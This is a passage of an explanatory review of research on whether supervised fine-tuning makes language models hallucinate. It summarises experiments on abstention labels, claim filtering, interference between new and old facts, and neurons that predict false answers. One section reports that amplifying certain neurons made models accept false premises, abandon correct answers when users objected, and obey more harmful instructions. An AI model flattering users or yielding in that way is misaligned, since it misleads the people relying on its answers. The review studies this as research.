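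- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The last model is the important control because it shows that the match between the labels and the model's own knowledge, not the mere presence of "I don't know" in the data, taught the model when to abstain. Kang and colleagues present these results as graphs without exact figures, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

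Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to guess. When Kang and colleagues used it instead of SFT, they gave the model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain on them, as it should, because a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 3(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.6.

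Before SFT, the base model already got most of its attempts at the unfamiliar questions wrong, even with a few solved examples in its prompt. So although the fine-tuning data control how the model responds to these questions, that doesn't mean SFT created the wrong answers.

### How much does relabelling help?

Gekhman and colleagues provide the missing figures from a similar test on PaLM 2-S. They took a training set that was half known and half unknown and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". All but the last row of the table, and the zeros in the abstention row, are calculated from their results.

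| | True answers, best point | "I don't know", best point | True answers, 50 passes | "I don't know", 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 43.0% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 57.0% | 22.4% | 61.2% | 21.2% |
| Abstained | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Right, of questions attempted | 43.0% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 61.8% |

At the best point, relabelling removed 61% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Declining the same share of questions at random would have removed 41% of each. The model therefore picked out many of the questions it would have got wrong, but far from all of them, since 38% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

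Deleting the unknown facts helps much less than relabelling them. It prevents most of the damage from long training, but the error rate is still about 57% at the best point in training, because a model trained only on known facts still answers every question. Guessing therefore doesn't require unknown facts in the SFT data. Most of the benefit of relabelling comes from teaching the model to decline to answer, which neither of the other training sets does.

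The number of errors we attribute to SFT depends on what we compare it with. At the best point, SFT on data that was half unknown facts caused almost no more errors than SFT without unknown facts. On the same model and test, ordinary SFT produced about 35 more wrong answers per 100 questions than SFT that teaches abstention.

### Removing unknown claims from long answers

A researcher can keep or replace the single answer to a short question, but a paragraph about a person may contain twenty claims, only a few of which the model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues therefore rewrote the training answers in Open Assistant 1 claim by claim.

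Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses the knowledge test described earlier, in which the base model answers questions about each claim. A second language model then rewrites each training answer without the claims that fail the test. One training answer said that dark matter accounts for about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten attempts, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the rewriter dropped that sentence and kept the rest. When too little remained, the rewriter replaced the whole answer with a refusal, as it did for 302 of 3,467 answers.

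Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original answers (standard SFT) and another on the rewritten answers, with five passes over the data for each. They tested both models on biographies and WildHalu, the two benchmarks they used for OLMo 3. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from their results.

| | Biographies, standard SFT | Biographies, Recall Rewrite | WildHalu, standard SFT | WildHalu, Recall Rewrite |
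|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, of 500 | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 | about 2,460 | about 1,160 |
| Unsupported, of claims checked | 64.0% | 43.8% | 23.4% | 15.8% |

The share of claims that were unsupported fell by about a third on both benchmarks. The number of unsupported claims fell by more, 78% in the biographies and 53% on WildHalu, because the model also produced fewer claims overall and refused many of the hardest prompts. The number of supported claims fell too, by half in the biographies and by nearly a quarter on WildHalu.

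A comparison limited to prompts that both models answered removes the effect of refusals:

| Average per answer, when both models answered | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, standard SFT | 14.7 | 15.6 | 51% |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 10.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| WildHalu, standard SFT | 17.1 | 4.5 | 21% |
| WildHalu, Recall Rewrite | 13.8 | 2.6 | 16% |

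Multiplying these averages by the number of prompts gives a rough breakdown. In the biographies, refusals account for nearly three quarters of the fall in unsupported claims. On WildHalu they account for about a third, and the rest comes from answers with fewer false claims.

The Recall Rewrite model mostly refused to write about people whom the standard SFT model described inaccurately. Of the 248 biographies that only the standard model wrote, 224 were less than 40% true. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show, while the Recall Rewrite model refused. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the standard model had made 21 claims, all supported. In a separate test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests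 for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The rewriter had wrongly put refusals to such prompts into the training data.

The fact-checking language models excluded claims that the retrieved evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. They also tended to accept vague claims, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer didn't exist. The two models being compared went through the same checks, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but the exact counts are less reliable.

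### Does it matter how many unknown claims remain?

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds refusals. To separate the effects of these changes, Becker and colleagues trained three more models on the same prompts. Each training set had the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and the sets differed only in the share of factual claims in those answers that were known. The rows for claims per answer are calculated from their figures.

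| Known claims in the ordinary answers | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: refusals | 214 | 13 | 4 |
| Biographies: supported, of claims checked | 51.8% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Biographies: unsupported claims per biography written | 8.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| WildHalu: refusals | 97 | 45 | 22 |
| WildHalu: supported, of claims checked | 84.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| WildHalu: unsupported claims per answer | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

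Raising the share of known claims in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 50% made almost no difference to the share of supported claims. Nearly all the gain came from removing the remaining unknown claims. With only three settings, we can't tell whether the gain builds gradually between 50% and 100% or appears only near 100%. About 79% of the factual claims in the original data are known, and standard SFT on that data did no better than the 50% setting. That hints that the gain appears only near 100%, but the original data also have more examples and none of the added refusals.

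The most striking result is that one model refused 214 biographies and another only 4, though all three were trained on 302 refusals. A likely reason is that refusals are informative only if the other examples don't contradict them. The prompts that received refusals tended to be less familiar. The base model had already learned 61% of the factual claims in their original answers, compared with 82% for the other prompts. Unfamiliarity is a good signal for refusal when all the ordinary answers rest on facts the base model had learned, but a much weaker one when those answers are full of facts it hadn't. This fits the imitation account well and resembles what Kang and colleagues found when they placed "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity.

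The number of refusals in the data also matters. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals in the Recall Rewrite data from 302 to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. The share with standard SFT was 36.0%, so about 60% of the improvement over standard SFT depended on the other 202 refusals.

The training answers differed in length between settings. They averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% setting but 12.6 in the 0% setting, because there were fewer unknown claims to keep. Models trained on shorter answers may write less and so make fewer errors per answer. This could explain why the 0% model made only slightly more unsupported claims per WildHalu answer than the 100% model, even though a clearly larger share of its claims was unsupported. Only the 50% model made many more unsupported claims per WildHalu answer.

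### FLAME and UNIT

Earlier methods tried to match the training answers to the model's knowledge with less work. In 2024, Lin, Gao and colleagues proposed FLAME, which replaces the human answers to factual prompts with answers written by the base model. Their reasoning was that a model can't write down facts it hasn't learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that training on these answers produced a more factual model than training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents, which introduce new facts.

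The method did not improve on standard SFT when Becker and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives the number of claims in each group, and the unsupported counts are again calculated.

| | Biographies: supported | Biographies: unsupported | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 5,061 | 9,000 | 8,059 | 2,460 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 9,830 | 7,882 | 2,920 |
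| FLAME's idea plus fact-checking | 3,663 | 5,000 | 7,842 | 1,950 |
| UNIT | 5,043 | 6,140 | 8,111 | 1,880 |

Becker and colleagues repeated only the SFT part of FLAME, and it did slightly worse than standard SFT. This doesn't test the whole method, because FLAME also extends beyond SFT, as Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) point out in *PRISM*.

A simple explanation for the failure is that a base model also guesses at facts it doesn't know, and training on those guesses rewards guessing, just as training on human answers to unfamiliar questions does. The third row supports this. Becker and colleagues had the base model write longer answers, checked them against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, and the new model made considerably fewer unsupported claims.

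UNIT, which Wu, Ni and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the human answers but removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. Compared with standard SFT, unsupported claims fell by 32% in the biographies and 24% on WildHalu, while the number of supported claims stayed almost the same. The UNIT model refused only three of the 1,000 prompts, so abstention can't explain the improvement. Removing uncertain claims from the training answers evidently made the model invent fewer claims, so this result may be the most informative of all for the causal question.

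### From small experiments to released models

Becker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on answers beyond the base model's knowledge drives hallucination. The three-way comparison supports this for their set-up, but none of the tests include results for the base model itself, so we can't say whether standard SFT raised the error rate or left it unchanged. FLAME's failure weakly suggests that the rate didn't rise much, since a model trained to imitate the base model's own factual answers made slightly more unsupported claims than one trained on human answers.

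The size of the effect also varies between models. When Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to the OLMo 3 7B base model, the unsupported share fell from 62.7% to 52.7% in the biographies and from 22.1% to 17.3% on WildHalu. These are relative reductions of 16% and 22%, compared with about a third for Qwen.

Their data set is tiny by current standards, with fewer than 3,500 examples. More data alone doesn't seem to help, since 65.6% of the claims in the biographies were still unsupported when the same Qwen base model was trained on Tülu 3's much larger SFT mixture. But nobody has shown that removing unknown claims from a mixture of that size would help as much as it did in the small one. It would also take a lot of compute, because the method asks the base model several questions about every claim.

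Finished models may already have lost much of the tendency that these experiments measure. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 4B model, which had more training on different data, refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies and had an unsupported share of 39.5%, slightly lower than the Recall Rewrite model's. Some developers also choose SFT data with this problem in mind; according to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers made sure that its instruction examples matched what the model had learned in pretraining. An experiment on unfiltered crowd-written answers may therefore overstate how much unknown facts in SFT data contribute to such a model's errors.

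## Does fine-tuning teach guessing or erase knowledge?

When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model until it had memorised unfamiliar facts, it started getting familiar ones wrong. The model may have learned to guess even on questions it could answer, or the training may have damaged its memory. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations and found that most of the loss comes from interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. Other experiments suggest that much of the lost knowledge is still in the model but is harder to recall. These results concern facts the model had already learned, so they provide little evidence about the answers it invents when it never knew the fact.

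### Losing known facts

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 16,000 short questions, half about facts it recalled reliably and half about facts it couldn't recall. They then tested it on other facts that it had recalled with every test prompt before training, so wrong answers measure factual forgetting.

Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two passes over the data, while the model was learning the format. It then fell to 78% as the model memorised the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%, so neither the format nor the length of training caused the loss. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

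Accuracy fell more, from 64% to 43%, on facts that the small model had recalled with only some prompts. But on the weakest facts, which the model had never given as its most probable answer, training on known facts alone lowered accuracy more than training on the mixture. Accuracy was 15–17% before training, about 14% after training on the mixture, and only 4–5% after training on known facts alone. Removing unknown facts from the data therefore doesn't protect everything the model knows. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only on easy facts may make less accessible ones harder to recall.

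### Place names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three ways SFT could cause hallucination. If SFT teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, the damage should be similar whatever the unknown facts are about. If the model runs out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how similar the new facts are to the old ones.

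To test these predictions, they invented locations and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the location was in, and the training procedure was the same for both kinds of name. The model learned all the new facts in every run.

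Fine-tuning on a million new facts with place-like names lowered the model's accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points. With identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the larger drop, because the model could store a million arbitrary pairs with so little loss. The kind of answer also made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million place-like locations and by 4 points with a million identifiers.

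They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each place-like name with tokens from the identifiers. The table gives the loss after training on 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal vectors for the invented names and for real cities, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
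|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 pp |
| Place-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 pp |
| Place-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 pp |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 pp |

The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so training didn't create this ordering.

This is strong evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't quite rule out a guessing habit, because habits can also generalise by similarity. A model could learn to guess about anything that looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still recall where Milan is. If it learned to guess about unfamiliar towns instead, it might start guessing about real towns that look like them. The wrong answers could help distinguish interference from guessing. Interference should shift the model's answers about a town towards the countries of the new names it most resembles, whereas general guesses should follow the overall frequency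 of countries in the training data.

### Why Bergadena might affect Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results by treating the model as an associative memory, which pairs each subject with an answer. Inside the model, each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory $W$, and the score it gives to answer $y$ for subject $x$, are

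$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model returns the answer with the highest score.

A training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ also changes the scores for an old subject $x_h$:

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. The first inner product depends only on the answers and shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The second measures how much the two keys overlap, which determines how much of the change reaches the old subject.

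Suppose that when the model is asked where Milan is, Italy scores 2 points higher than Greece. Each training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.1 for Bergadena. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, the step also raises Greece's relative score by 0.07 for Milan, and after 29 steps the model answers that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.05, that would take more than 400 steps, and the model would probably have learned the new fact and stopped changing long before then.

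Many new facts push Milan towards many different countries, so the pushes partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that their typical combined size grows with $\sqrt{S_h}$, where

$$S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle^2.$$

The model should therefore be more likely to forget an old fact when it learns more new facts, when those facts overlap more with the old one, and when the correct answer has a smaller lead over other answers. The last prediction fits the finding that the model lost more of the facts it had recalled only with some prompts.

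Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to rank conditions by how much forgetting they cause. But if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps, it ranks at least one pair of conditions wrongly. At an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers make $S_h$ at least about 200,000. Ten thousand place-like names can't bring it above 10,000, even if every name overlaps completely with the old subject. By the formula, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but the model lost about 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the names.

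One possible reason is that the vectors for unrelated texts often share a large component, which would make a raw similarity of 0.45 overstate the relevant overlap. The keys also moved during training, while the formula assumes they stay fixed. In the first pass, the vectors for held-out places shifted by about 5% (measured by cosine distance), whether the new facts used identifiers or place-like names. The shift later stayed at about 5% with identifiers but grew to about 11% with place-like names. This supports the idea that similar facts interfere, but the formula is at best a rough description of how.

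### Learning new facts without forgetting old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, it should be possible to learn new facts and keep the old ones by limiting the interference. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}},$$

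where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss and $L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises the model for moving its token probabilities away from the teacher's.

They also tried updating only some of the parameters. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Another method, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. The table gives each method's results on the original mixture of known and unknown facts.

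| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT, but its accuracy on old facts ended only about 2 points below the peak. Maintaining that accuracy evidently requires preserving the probabilities of plausible competing answers, not just keeping the parameters close to their earlier values. In the test with 10,000 place-like names, a penalty on changes to the parameters still left a drop in accuracy of about 10 points. A distillation penalty on only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens reduced the drop to about 3 points, while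 a penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect.

The attention-only run is perhaps the best evidence that learning to guess and forgetting are separate. The model trained on specific answers to 8,000 questions it couldn't answer, and learned almost none of those answers. It was therefore under constant pressure to answer without knowledge, yet it kept its knowledge of other facts. If imitating such answers were enough to damage known facts, the damage should have appeared here. (An appendix to the paper says that training all the attention parameters doesn't prevent forgetting, but this contradicts the paper's own results.)

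In the Alpaca run mentioned earlier, Kaplan and colleagues used more realistic data but tested the model on only 229 questions. Accuracy rose from 0.820 in the base model to 0.869 after three passes of standard SFT, then fell to 0.795 after five. The final model got about six more questions wrong than the base model, which may be chance in such a small test. It got about 17 more wrong than after three passes, which is better evidence of forgetting.

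The runs with self-distillation and attention-only training ended at 0.852 and 0.860, both above the base model. Instruction data can therefore improve a model's recall of known facts, presumably because practice with the format helps. In this experiment, standard SFT first improved recall and then lost all of that gain, but there is only weak evidence that it left the model worse than it started.

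### Is the knowledge still there?

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, show how SFT could make a model ignore knowledge that it still has. They analysed a transformer with a single attention layer that reads a subject and a question type. The score of an answer $y$ is

$$\alpha\,v_y(\text{subject}) + (1-\alpha)\,v_y(\text{question}),$$

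where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject, and $v_y$ is how strongly each token suggests $y$.

Suppose we ask a model for the occupation of a little-known chemist. Her name gives 5 points to "chemist" and 1 to "actor". The question alone gives 0 to "chemist" and 3 to "actor", because many of the people in the training text are actors. With equal attention to the name and the question, "chemist" wins by 2.5 to 2. If $\alpha$, the attention on her name, falls to 0.3, "actor" wins by 2.4 to 1.5, although the association between her name and "chemist" hasn't changed. For a better-known chemist whose name gives 10 points to "chemist" instead of 5, the right answer would still win, by 3 to 2.4.

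Training on obscure facts can cause this shift. If a training example is about an obscure actor's occupation, the word "occupation" predicts the answer better than the name does, so the model learns to pay more attention to that word. This affects its answers about anyone's occupation. Training on well-known facts has the opposite effect, because the name then predicts the answer better.

In this account, learning to guess and losing access to knowledge are the same change. The generic answer resembles the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions, but it replaces answers the model could otherwise have given.

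To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on either well-known or obscure facts. Both sets contained questions about countries, sports and occupations, and the answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". The test questions had other answers, so repeating the training answers couldn't help. The model trained on well-known facts answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 37.4% for the one trained on obscure facts. The gap was small for the most popular test subjects and widened as less popular ones were included, as the theory predicts. The model trained on obscure facts also attended less to the subject's name.

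Both models did better than the base model, which got 20.1% right when asked without solved examples. Training on obscure facts therefore reduced the benefit of SFT but didn't make the model worse than the base model prompted this way. Obscure facts can have this effect even when the model already knows them. In a separate simulation, all the fine-tuning facts had appeared in pretraining and the model could recall them in their original format, but training on the rarer ones still led to lower accuracy on other facts.

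In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of these 2,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000. In each of four further runs, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had never read about.

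| Attribute with unknown facts | Right after known-only SFT | Right after SFT with unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by about half, while accuracy on every other attribute fell by at most 3.2 points. The model's attention to the person's name also fell. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its values before training, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute. This suggests that the change in attention partly causes the errors.

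Their most direct evidence that the knowledge survives comes from changing the order of the training data. They trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same data shuffled. The known facts in training did not include the test facts, so the model can't have relearned the test facts from them. The method also helped when the final examples contained no known facts about the attribute being tested. The earlier losses must therefore have been largely failures of recall.

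Accuracy also fell in a larger model and on questions about real people. When the questions covered real people, organisations and other subjects, the same small model lost 37% of its accuracy on the affected kind of question. A model with 32 billion parameters lost 74% on the invented people, although it had only one pass over the data instead of three. These losses are relative, so a 37% loss would reduce an accuracy of 50% to about 32%, and a 74% loss would reduce it to about 13%.

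### Similar names or similar questions?

In these studies, new or obscure facts can make a model worse at recalling others, but they give different explanations of how the damage spreads. In the theory of Ghosal and colleagues, training on any poorly known subject can draw attention away from all subjects in questions of the same type. Training on a million random identifiers should therefore have done harm, yet Kaplan and colleagues found almost no loss. Training only the attention layers should also have been risky, but it wasn't. This may be because half the examples in that run were well-known facts, which, under the theory, should keep attention on the names.

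Dang and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters. They trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd, and then tested them on variants of those questions:

| Variant of the training question | Tokens shared | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
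| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Some variants changed the question's meaning but hardly changed its wording, such as asking whether the birth year was even instead of odd. Performance fell much more on these than on paraphrases.

These results don't contradict the interference account. Dang and colleagues made all their names by combining English first names with 250 Chinese surnames, so the unknown people had names much like those of the people in the test. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, these names should interfere with each other. But similar names can't explain why unknown birth years damaged recall of birth years so much more than recall of universities. The overlap that matters is probably in the whole question, both the name and the wording. Kaplan and colleagues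 used a single question in their test of invented names, so they couldn't have seen the effect of wording.

SFT isn't the only stage of training at which a model might lose access to old facts while learning new ones, either. Dang and colleagues also used the new questions and answers in continued pretraining, where the model trains on running text. The losses were mild with few parameter updates and severe with many. In one version with more updates, accuracy on birth years fell from 41.9% to 1.9%.

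### Questions the model could never answer

The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues weaken the imitation account as an explanation of lost knowledge. But the account mainly concerns invented answers to questions the model never could answer, which Kaplan and colleagues exclude from their definition of hallucination. Self-distillation also doesn't teach the model to abstain, so a self-distilled model can keep nearly everything it knew and still invent birthdays for people it knows nothing about.

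In the earlier example, a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 400. Suppose SFT makes it forget 15% of the answers it knew. It then makes 490 errors, but only the 90 new ones count as hallucinations by Kaplan and colleagues' definition. If self-distillation cuts the forgetting to 2%, hallucinations by that definition fall by 87%, from 90 to 12, but total errors fall by only 16%, from 490 to 412.

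Some hallucinated details seem to come from the fine-tuning data. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on several public instruction sets. When a tuned model gave incorrect details, the tokens in those details often came from fine-tuning examples about similar concepts. This happened more when they updated all the parameters than when they used LoRA, which left most of each answer close to what the base model would have written.

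We would expect interference to cause this borrowing, with "Greece" carrying over from Bergadena to Milan. But a model that had never learned where a town is could also guess "Greece" by borrowing from a similar example. Borrowed details therefore show where the content of a false answer came from, but not whether SFT caused the error. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether the base model could answer the question and, if it couldn't, whether it would have abstained.

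## What do models' internal signals say about the origin?

Researchers can also look for the origin of hallucinations in a model's internal activity. If a base model's activity already differs between questions it can and can't answer, SFT didn't create that difference. Several groups have found such differences, and one concludes that hallucination itself arises in pretraining. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model represents something related to not knowing before any SFT, but that later training strongly affects whether it guesses or abstains.

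### A few neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Cheng Gao and colleagues (2025) searched six instruction-tuned models for neurons (single units of the feed-forward layers) whose activity predicts false answers. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, excluding questions on which the model abstained.

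They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself, ignoring filler such as "The answer is". The contribution of neuron $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the layer's output vector and $h_j$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. A logistic regression learned to predict false answers from these contributions. Its loss included a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

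The table compares classifiers that use H-neurons with classifiers that use the same number of random neurons. Half of the test answers were right and half wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns concern questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| | Share of all neurons | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, H-neurons | Invented things, random | Invented things, H-neurons |
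|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

H-neurons did better than random neurons everywhere except on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B. But random neurons also beat chance on TriviaQA, so the signal isn't confined to a few special neurons.

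Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, when they repeated the search in the tuned models Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They could again predict errors, but for 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma, the classifier had left out other neurons with highly correlated activity. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily.

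The signal also depends on the task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five tuned models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. This result is evidence against a single signal for every kind of error. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that their classifiers carried over from trivia to biomedical questions, because some of the six tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities in code, hardly test factual recall.

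### What happens when researchers scale the neurons?

To find out whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3. The models generally became more compliant as activity increased, though not always steadily. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and followed misleading passages in the prompt. They also gave up more correct answers when the user objected, and obeyed more harmful instructions. On average, compliance rose by about 3.0 percentage points per unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly nine and seven points over the full range.

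Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that guessing is one form of it. That is plausible, but none of the four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions from memory. Repeating a false claim from a passage in the prompt, for example, is different from guessing at a fact the model can't recall.

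Cavus and colleagues also tested ordinary questions from TriviaQA. Switching the neurons off in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Their scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so the model may have become slightly more cautious or slightly less capable. Either way, the change was too small to account for many of its errors.

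### Does the signal come from pretraining?

Gao and colleagues then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the same six models. AUROC was above chance for every model on all three question sets, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. They also ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. A typical neuron would rank 0.5, but H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons arise in pretraining and that tuning largely preserves them.

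As a claim about the signal, this is well supported. It doesn't follow that the false answers also come from pretraining. Suppose again that a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and that an internal signal flags 320 of the 400 it can't answer. If the model ignores the signal and always answers, it makes 400 errors. If it abstains whenever the signal is on, it makes 80. The same signal in the base version is therefore compatible with three histories:

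- SFT taught a cautious model to guess, and errors rose from 80 to 400.
- The base version always guessed, SFT changed nothing, and errors stayed at 400.
- Tuning taught a guessing model to use the signal, and errors fell from 400 to 80.

The transfer test can't distinguish between these because it measures how well the signal separates wrong answers from right ones, not how often the model answers when the signal is on. Gao and colleagues left out abstentions, so they selected neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones, which may not be the neurons that control whether the model answers. They also ended each base-model prompt with "Answer:", which strongly encourages the model to guess.

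The evidence on weights also doesn't rule out a role for tuning. A rank of 0.58 means the neurons changed only a little less than average, and tuning could alter behaviour by changing how later layers use the neurons' output. Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons only in tuned models, so tuning could have created the link between the neurons and compliance.

The imitation account requires the base model to have some such signal. Schulman assumed that models have one in his proposal to teach them when to express doubt. Finding the signal before SFT supports that assumption but doesn't show whether ordinary SFT teaches the model to ignore it.

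The signal may also miss false answers that come from a strong but misleading association with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In a LLaMA model, methods that detect errors from internal activity had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on these false answers. A model could therefore make such errors even if SFT had taught it to abstain whenever the signal was on.

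### Behaviour can change while the signal stays

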